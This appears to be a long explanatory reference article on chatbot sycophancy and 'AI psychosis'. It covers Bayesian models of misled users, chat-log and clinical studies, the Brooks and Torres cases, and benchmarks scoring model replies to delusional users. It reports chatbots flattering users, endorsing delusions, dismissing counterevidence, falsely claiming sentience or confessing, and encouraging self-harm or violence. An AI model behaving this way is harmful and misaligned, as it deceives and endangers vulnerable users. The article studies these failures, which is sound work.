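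A chatbot that invents facts might do harm without agreeing with the user. To separate the effect of invention from that of agreement, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made up replies at random. Naive users fell for falsehoods less often with this chatbot than with the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. When every reply is invented, the model implies a rate of about 23% over 100 rounds if the inventions are random and 50% if they agree with the user.

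A chatbot that selects true facts misleads Maya more slowly. If she says that the vaccine is dangerous, the chance that at least one of the chatbot's two facts supports her is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If she says that it is safe, the chatbot has to report a fact pointing to danger only when both facts do, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. When she considers danger and safety equally likely, these chances average 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about 71% confident in danger, most replies support it, even though all of them are true. About 15% of naive users would eventually reach 99% confidence with a chatbot that always selected facts this way.

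This figure depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from. With ten, it would find one supporting the falsehood 99% of the time, so selecting facts would be nearly as effective as inventing them. Real chatbots can choose from far more than ten facts about vaccines.

Selected examples can mislead people too. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with more examples from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers are even. If someone guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12, the example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. Only 5.9% of people using an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points in the first group and fell by 57 in the second.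 More people in the random group left without giving a final rating, which makes the confidence comparison less certain, and people have little at stake in a number puzzle.

### Is the naive user an "ideal Bayesian"?

The naive user applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but she is wrongly certain that the chatbot is impartial. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can reduce complete certainty, so the chatbot could agree with her a hundred times in a row, including every time she changed her mind, without making her suspicious. Batista and Griffiths state this assumption explicitly. In their version, a Bayesian user is misled because she treats examples chosen to fit her guess as a fair sample of the world.

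Philosophers and psychologists have shown that a mistaken view of a source can lead people who reason correctly to opposite conclusions. Suppose two neighbours read the same newspaper article calling a vaccine safe. One thinks the newspaper is twice as likely to print such an article if the vaccine is safe, so she doubles her odds that it is safe. The other thinks the newspaper mostly prints reassuring articles when there is something to hide, and is twice as likely to print this one if the vaccine is dangerous, so he halves his odds. If she already leaned towards thinking the vaccine was safe and he towards thinking it was dangerous, their beliefs are now further apart. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that some cases of this kind are consistent with correct updating.

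But neither neighbour could have predicted which way the newspaper would move them. Dorst (2023) explains in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian models require a person's present confidence to equal her best estimate of her future confidence. If Maya expected an hour with the chatbot to make her more worried about vaccines, she should either be more worried already or plan to discount what it told her. The naive user can't do either, because she doesn't know that the chatbot's replies depend on her opinions.

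The informed user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both the chatbot and the vaccine. If the chatbot nearly always agrees with her, she discounts its replies and her belief about the vaccine stays close to 50%, so her risk of being misled falls when sycophancy is obvious. At moderate values of π, the replies are still informative enough to deserve some trust, and she is occasionally misled because she trusts them.

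Selectively presented truths are more dangerous to her than invented claims, probably because their pattern is harder to detect. Random invented claims can be even harder to detect because they don't follow her opinions. When π is 0.8 or more, random invented claims mislead informed users more often than sycophantic ones do.

These differences are between small numbers. The charts for informed users go up to only 1.5%, while those for naive users go up to 60%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

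### A limit on false certainty

The informed user's low risk is not a lucky result of the chosen numbers. The following argument is this reference's own. Suppose that an informed user has 19,800 conversations about different vaccines, half of them dangerous and half safe. Suppose also that she understands how chatbots choose their replies and that the values of π are distributed just as she expects. Her confidence is then accurate on average: when she reaches 99% confidence that a vaccine is dangerous, she is right at least 99% of the time. Even if she reached it in all 9,900 conversations about dangerous vaccines, she could reach it in at most 100 of those about safe ones:

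100 ÷ 9,900 = 1/99, or about 1%

The same limit follows from her odds. A reply multiplies her odds of danger by its probability if the vaccine is dangerous, divided by its probability if the vaccine is safe. When the vaccine is in fact safe, the average multiplier is:

sum over replies of (probability if safe) × (probability if dangerous ÷ probability if safe) = sum of (probability if dangerous) = 1

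Her average odds therefore stay at 1, where they began. Since odds can't be negative, they can reach 99 in at most 1 in 99 conversations, because any more would raise the average above 1. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the chance of *ever* reaching 99 to 1, however long the conversation lasts.

The limit applies to the average over her prior for π. At some values of π she may be misled more often than 1 in 99 times, as long as she is misled less often at others, which fits the rise and fall in the simulations. The limit also weakens if her expectations are wrong. If very sycophantic chatbots were ten times as common as she thought, the limit could rise to 10 in 99, or about 10%. Most real users presumably fall between the naive user and the perfectly informed one.

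Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to a courtroom example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and she convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor has to report his findings honestly but can choose which investigation to run. He designs one that incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60 people, even though she knows what the prosecutor is doing.

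The example shows that understanding a manipulator's strategy doesn't make someone immune to it. But the prosecutor's large gain depends on the judge's low threshold. If she convicted only at 99%, he could get just one innocent person convicted for every 99 guilty ones, and would gain about 0.3 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 30. A sycophantic chatbot might therefore often move a well-informed user from doubt to slight belief, but it could seldom make her certain of a falsehood.

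Dorst's own theory offers a possible way around the limit. He argues that evidence can be ambiguous, so that a rational person is unsure how to respond to it. Suppose someone tries to complete a word with missing letters. If she finds a solution, she becomes certain that one exists. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is none or she has missed it, so her confidence that one exists falls only a little. On average her confidence rises, and she can predict this in advance. A chatbot that makes the case for a user's idea clear and leaves the case against it ambiguous might have the same effect on a careful person. Dorst developed the theory to explain political disagreement, and nobody appears to have applied it to chatbots.

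Chandra and colleagues are therefore right that sycophancy can raise the risk of false certainty even for someone who reasons correctly and knows about it. But the high rates come from users who are certain of something false about the chatbot before they start. A real person may be bad at probability and still do better than these naive users, because she can start to distrust the chatbot after repeated compliments. This weakens the researchers' view, as reported in The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, that their user is an upper bound on human robustness and that real people should do worse.

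### Outside the model

The simulations don't show how many real users are at risk, partly because nobody knows the right value of π. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues for values of 50% to 70% in leading models. Batista and Griffiths report that the same study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but that models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot chooses its facts to suit an opinion. The values may also be out of date, since ChatGPT-5 was much less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o on a benchmark cited in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

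The model also leaves out Maya's friends, doctor and newspaper. Adding them would help, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose she is nearly certain the vaccine is dangerous and the chatbot always agrees. Each reply takes her one step further from the truth. An ordinary outside fact, which points to safety 60% of the time and to danger 40%, brings her back by 0.2 steps on average, so she would need more than five such facts per reply to move toward the truth. One very strong piece of evidence could do more. If it were 1,000 times as likely with a safe vaccine as with a dangerous one, it would cut her confidence in the danger from 99% to about 9%.

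Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They assume that a user tends to return to her usual view, and they multiply how strongly the chatbot echoes her by how much she likes flattery. In one version, she begins to drift towards one side or the other when the product exceeds 1. If her liking for flattery is 1.2, an echo of 0.8 gives 0.96 and she settles down, but an echo of 0.9 gives 1.08 and she drifts. Strong outside evidence can bring her back. The result is mathematical, and the researchers did not measure either quantity in real users.

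Emotion and sleep are also missing. Maya is as careful in round 100 as in round 1, but a frightened person still typing at four in the morning may treat a weak reply as strong evidence. False beliefs also don't harm Maya or become part of her identity. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted real chat logs better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. This supports the idea of a loop, but it isn't evidence that the people in it were reasoning well.

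Finally, Maya never tries to prove herself wrong. She could ask for the best evidence against her view, or open a second conversation, claim to believe the opposite and see whether the chatbot still agrees. Checking only surprising answers can encourage sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to make some answers sycophantic, even though agreement itself earns it nothing. If users check at a constant rate, the best policy is to exaggerate away from what they believe. Maya would therefore have to check some of the answers she liked, even though she has the least reason to doubt them.

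## What is known about people who became deluded while using chatbots?

Conversations that people kept and later gave to researchers or journalists are the closest evidence of what happens when an excited or frightened person talks to a chatbot for weeks. Simulated users such as Maya can't show this. Hospitals and AI companies have also tried to count people in trouble, but their figures measure different things.

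### What the transcripts contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey that the researchers publicised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who feel that AI has harmed them.

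The researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how often intensive use is harmless. Most volunteers must have come to see their experience as harmful, because someone who still believes that a chatbot has chosen him as its prophet has little reason to answer a survey about harm. The study therefore probably has too few people who kept their delusions. The researchers mostly had no diagnoses, so "delusional" describes what people wrote and is not a clinical finding.

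Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, and AI sentience was a theme in nine logs. One user came to believe they had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another was writing a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a character, and fell in love with it. A third came to believe OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

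Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for things that might appear in a single message, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings or a user's wish to hurt someone. A version of Google's Gemini model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. Most codes required a score of at least 7 to count as a match, and the others, including those about suicide and violence, required at least 9.

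Seven of the researchers checked a sample of 20 messages per code without seeing the model's answers, with three people judging each message. The table gives some of the main rates from the study's preprint. It also gives the number of the model's matches in the sample that most raters confirmed. The rates are averages across users, so the person with 121,415 messages counts the same as the person with 125.

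| What the message contained | Share of chatbot or user messages | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional idea | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
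| User expresses a delusional idea | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% | No matches in the sample |

Across all 560 sampled messages, the model agreed with the majority of raters 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The model answered yes for 53% of the messages and the raters for 34%, so random answers at those rates would agree about 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

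(0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The raters agreed with one another only slightly better (0.61 on a similar measure), so these labels are partly a matter of opinion.

However, the model's mistakes were mostly false matches. In the half of the sample that was chosen at random, the model found 49 matches and the raters found 25, so many of the rates are probably too high. If only 4 in 13 matches for "grand significance" are real, the true rate would be about 12% instead of 37.5%, though 13 messages are too few to be sure. The figures for claims of sentience are much more reliable.

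In the published version of the study, over 70% of what the chatbots wrote counted as sycophantic, and signs of delusion appeared in over 45% of messages from users and chatbots combined. Both categories are broad. Sycophancy includes encouraging someone and restating what they said, which good therapists also do. Signs of delusion include talk of souls or cosmic awakening, even if the user doesn't take it literally. The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots may praise people who are planning a holiday just as often, and may also tell people who chat for months without coming to harm that they are geniuses.

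The code for dismissing counterevidence is the most relevant to epistemic instability. In one example, a first run didn't produce the result that a user's idea predicted. The chatbot replied that this didn't mean the idea was wrong, only that they were still in "Phase 1" of verifying it. Another user, in discussions about whether AI was sentient, showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted what it had told them. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

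The model found 6,145 such messages, with at least five in 16 of the 19 logs. The 2.7% rate is a share of all the chatbots' messages, so it doesn't show how much of the counterevidence they dismissed. That depends on how often counterevidence came up, which Moore and colleagues did not count. If it came up in 3% of the chatbots' messages, they dismissed nearly all of it, but if it came up in 30%, they dismissed less than a tenth. The researchers also couldn't check the model's accuracy on this code, because none of the 20 sampled messages counted as a match.

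Moore and colleagues report that all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they did after other messages at the same stage. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic in conversations that already absorbed them.

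Two researchers confirmed by hand that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages and thoughts of violence towards others in 82. After the suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge with her at his side if he still wanted to.

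The figure of 33.3% is uncertain because a model labelled the chatbots' replies and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. In that sample, most raters rejected seven of the ten replies that the model had marked as facilitating violence. The figure also depends heavily on a few people's conversations, since only two of the 19 users expressed violent thoughts more than four times. It is a poor guide to how chatbots generally respond to violent thoughts, but the reply about the girlfriend would be dangerous even if such replies were very rare.

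### What users remember

Transcripts leave out most of a person's life, but interviews can fill in some of it. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional episode while using a chatbot. Participants often started with practical tasks, such as creative work, and only later used the chatbot for emotional support, role play or intensive collaboration. It strongly validated them as they developed technical projects or sweeping theories with it. Some came to treat it as an "intellectual authority", and several decided it was alive.

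Some of them acted on their beliefs by publicising work they had done with the chatbot, contacting outsiders or trying to obtain patents. They also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Applying for a patent means showing the idea to a patent office, so these users were not simply hiding from other people's judgement, as Irene does when she takes the back streets.

Interviews can reveal why someone stayed up all night or stopped seeing friends, but hindsight may alter the answers. Someone who has concluded that a chatbot misled her may remember its early replies as more persuasive than they were. Many of the people interviewed also took part in the chat-log study, so the interviews are not independent support for it. But their accounts matched their logs, which suggests they were not inventing the conversations.

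### Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres

Allan Brooks, the Canadian man mentioned earlier who thought he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory, was a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed his conversation with ChatGPT for The New York Times in August 2025. In May of that year, Brooks's young son showed him a video about the number pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain it. He then made some vague remarks about how mathematics describes the world, which ChatGPT praised as deeply insightful.

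Over 21 days and about 300 hours, these remarks grew into a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told Brooks the theory had broken a widely used form of encryption in a simulation. He believed the world's computer systems were at risk, so he wrote to security experts and government agencies. Hardly anyone answered, and ChatGPT suggested this was because his findings were so serious. The silence should have lowered his confidence, but this explanation made it seem to support the theory.

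Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times, and it reassured him. Suppose it would have reassured him 98% of the time if his theory was sound and 95% of the time if it was nonsense. Each reassurance should have multiplied his odds that the theory was sound by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. Even fifty independent reassurances should have multiplied those odds by only about 5, and his were not independent, because they all came from the same long conversation.

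A different chatbot finally changed his mind. Brooks described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and it replied that the chance that the theory was true was close to zero. If Gemini was nine times as likely to say this about a worthless theory as about a sound one, this one reply should have divided his odds that the theory was sound by 9, outweighing all fifty reassurances. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the theory was not real.

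Gemini might not have helped if it had joined the conversation earlier. Hill and Freedman had Gemini and Claude continue parts of Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT, and both went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had. Starting a fresh conversation therefore probably mattered more than switching to a different company's model. Brooks also gave up the belief when a source he trusted contradicted it, so it was less fixed than most delusions that psychiatrists treat.

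*They Asked ChatGPT Questions* (Hill, 2025) describes how Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, checked his beliefs with the chatbot that had encouraged them. When he asked ChatGPT about the idea that reality is a computer simulation, it told him that he was one of a few souls placed in a false world to wake others up. He followed its advice to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and see less of other people. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that an unnamed man who appears to be Torres spent up to 16 hours a day talking to the chatbot.

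When Torres became suspicious and accused ChatGPT of lying, it confessed and said that it had also manipulated twelve other people and was now reforming itself. Torres believed this too, and made it his mission to protect what he thought was a sentient AI with a conscience. ChatGPT can't recall its conversations with other users, so the confession was as baseless as the original story. Brooks had turned to a second source when he had doubts, whereas Torres accepted a new story from ChatGPT.

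A transcript like Brooks's can show who introduced an idea and how the other side responded, but not what he would have believed in May 2025 if he had asked a mathematician about pi.

### How many people does this happen to?

John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients when he started to read about "AI psychosis", but he told the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came. He says clinicians in emergency departments and outpatient clinics see something very different from what the press describes. But people like Brooks might never visit either place, so clinicians may see few of them even if there are many.

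Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, by contrast, thought they were seeing more patients with delusions about AI, so Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the centre's medical records. *JAMA Psychiatry* published their study in October 2026, and Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports the results. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, the researchers classified 28, or about 1 in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use.

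For the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept only people whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and sorted each patient's use of AI into one of four categories. A chatbot could be a catalyst that brought on new symptoms, an amplifier that made existing symptoms worse, a co-author of the delusion, or the object of the delusion.

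The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of the 28 cases, an object in 21%, and rarely a catalyst. Yet 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis. That is 18 amplifier cases and 17 first episodes, so at least seven patients must have been in both groups. This makes sense if a first episode builds up gradually, because a person can have odd experiences for weeks or months before anyone would diagnose psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage "are hungry for answers". Irene was at this stage when strangers' coughs had started to seem significant and she did not yet know why.

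The 28 cases are a small and uncertain basis for these percentages. Nobody has clinically validated the rating system, and the raters had only what doctors wrote down. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, points out that patients who tell a doctor they use a chatbot may still not reveal what they discussed with it. The raters must often have found it hard to tell whether the chatbot had started a symptom or strengthened one.

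Østergaard and two colleagues searched psychiatric service records from a Danish region with about 1.4 million residents. According to Petrova, the records covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers read each note independently.

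Chatbot use seemed to harm 38 patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 cases. Other patients had suicidal thoughts, or used a chatbot to fixate on counting calories. But 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

The records don't show what share of patients who use chatbots are harmed by them. Of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbot use, 38 (30%) had entries describing harm, but doctors there did not routinely ask about chatbots and are presumably more likely to write about one when something has gone wrong. If even 10% of the 54,000 patients used chatbots, the notes mentioned only about 1 in 43 of those users. Harmful entries became more frequent over time, but Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as saying this was probably due in part to greater awareness among staff. He also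 thinks there are far more cases than the records contain.

### Why the figures can't be compared

AI companies can count conversations that doctors never learn about. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this would be 560,000 of the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025.

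Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an automated method to look for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming that someone was persecuting the user. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to do so. The researchers did not know what users believed afterwards, so this figure does not measure actual harm.

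Three of the resulting percentages are almost identical, but the similarity is a coincidence.

| Source | Result | Share of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt records | 0.013% | Mental health patients over about 40 months | Psychosis linked to chatbot use |
| Danish records | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients over nearly three years | Any apparent harm from a chatbot |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users active in one week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
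| Anthropic | 0.08% | Conversations | Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality |

The hospitals counted patients, including those who didn't use chatbots. OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations, regardless of whether anyone was ill. Someone who had fifty problem conversations would count once by OpenAI's method but fifty times by Anthropic's.

OpenAI's figure also covers only one week, so we can't work out a yearly total from it. The total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The real number is presumably somewhere in between.

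Rare conditions are also hard to count automatically, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million users, which would account for most of the 560,000. It might also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe a delusion calmly.

Even if OpenAI's figure were exact, it would not measure how many people ChatGPT had made ill. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects about 1 in 300 people (0.33%), and many of them presumably use chatbots. OpenAI's figure could therefore consist entirely of people who would have been ill anyway, or it could include many who would otherwise have been well.

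### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, describes in López González, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a "chicken and egg" problem. Talking to a chatbot all night might cause someone's delusions, result from delusions that were already developing, or both.

Some people would have had a psychotic episode even without using a chatbot. In the general population, very roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of 800 million chatbot users would develop one each year even if chatbots were harmless, and many of them would have been using a chatbot shortly before. Case reports, however many there are, can't show that the number is higher. To show that, researchers would need to know how often psychosis begins in similar people who don't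 use chatbots.

Delusions also draw on whatever technology is around, so AI can feature in a delusion without the person having talked to a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues linked the psychosis of 28 patients to chatbot use, and found another 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. Only 29% of the patients without documented use were in their first episode, compared with 61% of those who had used chatbots. It isn't obvious why the two groups would differ so much if chatbots only supplied a topic. Age is one possible reason, since people in a first episode tend to be younger and may use chatbots more.

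Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 14 hours a day on average, and Torres for up to 16. Deluded people would tend to be heavy users whether chatbot use causes delusions or delusions cause people to use chatbots more. A man who thinks he is saving the world's computers, for example, has a strong reason to keep working. None of these studies compared rates of delusion in light and heavy users, or established whether use or delusion increased first.

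The timing of cases is slightly more informative. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been equally likely throughout the study period, about 16 would have come after the release. Bergson and colleagues point out that this model was known for its sycophancy. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and from mid-2025 doctors had heard of "AI psychosis" and had a reason to ask about it. GPT-4o also accounts for 81% of the messages in Moore and colleagues' logs where the model was known, but a large share would be expected because it was ChatGPT's standard model for over a year.

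The order of messages within a conversation is better evidence of a chatbot's influence than the order of events over months. Brooks had no theory about encryption when he asked ChatGPT about pi. The theory grew out of replies that he kept, quoted and built on, and ChatGPT produced the false report that it worked. He probably wouldn't have reached the same detailed belief that month by himself. But a transcript can't rule out that he would have become absorbed in some other grand idea.

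A person's vulnerability and a chatbot can both be causes of the same episode, though people sometimes cite vulnerability as an alternative to blaming the chatbot. Suppose a vulnerable woman became deluded while using ChatGPT, but would have stayed well that year if she had never opened it. Then her vulnerability and the chatbot both caused her episode. The chatbot could be ruled out as a cause only if she would have become just as ill, at about the same time, without it.

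Neither Brooks nor Torres had a known history of mental illness, so their cases count against the idea that only people with an existing diagnosis are at risk. Ms. A's case does too, because she had never been psychotic, although she had depression. All three may still have been vulnerable, since everyone who has a first psychotic episode has no history of psychosis until then. Torres was also taking ketamine. Brooks had been using more cannabis than usual, but he had used it for years without such problems and doubted that it played a part.

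It is unclear whether Brooks was mentally ill. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his therapist later told him he was not mentally ill. If the therapist was right, a chatbot can lead a healthy person into an extraordinary false belief without making him psychotic. Brooks would then have had epistemic instability for three weeks, because he kept testing his belief against a chatbot that would have reassured him whether he was right or wrong.

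*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. That standard of proof is fair, but it is more plausible that chatbots worsen psychosis than that they cause it. A chatbot can make a delusion worse just by adding details, explaining away objections or keeping someone awake, and the transcripts contain many examples of the first two. Starting psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well would require much more, and the Vanderbilt raters seldom thought this had happened.

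A chatbot can also make an illness worse without strengthening a belief. Shah and Morrin attribute their patient's psychosis mainly to drugs, but they think ChatGPT was one of several influences on how he engaged with treatment. A patient who trusts a chatbot's advice over his doctor's may stay ill for longer, even if the chatbot did not help cause the illness.

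## What do experiments on chatbots and their users show?

Experiments, unlike transcripts, can show how different chatbots answer the same user and how similar people respond to different chatbots. Some researchers present several chatbots with the same deluded user (fictional, simulated or copied from a real transcript) and score the replies. Others give volunteers an agreeable or a less agreeable chatbot and measure any change in their opinions. It would be unethical to have people prone to psychosis use a flattering chatbot for weeks, so evidence about chatbots and evidence about people come from different experiments.

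### One deluded user, five chatbots

The first tests were short and found large differences between models. In Tim Hua's simulations for *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), one reply from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro praised "a Copernican-level shift in perspective", while one from the Chinese model Kimi K2 recommended "immediate clinical help". A month later, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models, each in 16 conversations of 12 turns. The replies averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how far they confirmed the user's delusion.

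Twelve turns is very little compared with the three weeks Brooks spent on his theory, so Luke Nicholls and colleagues wrote a much longer conversation for *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. One of them played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, and talked to GPT-5 for 116 turns. Lee came to believe that the world was a computer simulation he could edit, and the chatbot took the name Anima and claimed to be becoming conscious.

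The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models as if each had written the chatbot's half, and added a new message from Lee. In one such message he proposed to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wanted to hide his beliefs from a psychiatrist. The models answered each of twelve messages three times, with none of the earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. They answered four other messages only with the whole conversation. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

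| Model | Released | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The differences among the top three models were not significant, even though two were from late 2025 and the third was eighteen months older.

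The long conversation made GPT-4o's replies much riskier. Its risk score was 0.77 without the history, 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Grok was risky from the first message. When Lee wrote that his reflection was a malevolent being, Grok told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. It seems to have treated his message as the start of a story. But Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies as the conversation got longer. A single message about a haunted mirror could be fiction, whereas 116 turns of growing conviction leave little doubt that something is wrong with Lee.

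The study used only one version of Lee, and each model answered each message only once. But the researchers repeated two of the tests five times to see how much the replies varied by chance. Claude took the same position every time, while Grok affirmed Lee's suicidal thoughts in four replies and hedged in the fifth.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real users' conversations instead of a fictional patient's. It drew 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from the chat logs described earlier, covering 18 of the 19 users. For each user message, a model received everything up to that point and wrote a reply. The original chatbot's reply then replaced the model's before the next user message, so a cautious answer could not change the course of the conversation. GPT-5.1 scored the new replies.

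The researchers chose a separate set of excerpts for each behaviour. This table gives the percentage of replies that showed three of them.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Dismisses counterevidence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 5.7 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 4.4 | 37.4 |
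| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 70.0 |

When answering the same messages, GPT-4o endorsed delusions 36.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 1.2% of the time, a very large improvement. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original chatbots would exaggerate the progress. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. The researchers had picked these excerpts because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt by the same model would usually look better. The original chatbots may also have had memories of the user and hidden instructions that the test lacked.

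A low rate per reply can also add up for someone who talks to a chatbot all night. If GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one endorsement in 100 such replies would be:

1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, or 70%

Claude Opus 4.7 would produce about twelve. But one endorsement in 100 replies may do little harm, and few conversations consist entirely of messages this difficult.

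Some newer models did worse than older ones. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on most kinds of delusional reply. Google's larger model endorsed delusions in 60% of replies in version 2.5 and 32% in version 3.1, while the rate for its small, cheap model rose from 48% to 62%. Giving a model more time to reason made no clear difference. In one case, the Chinese model Qwen generated reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could be alive "within the narrative".

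A chatbot that rarely endorses delusions can still fail to discourage self-harm. The smallest Qwen model endorsed delusions in only 9% of replies, a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.7's, but it discouraged self-harm only 5.7% of the time.

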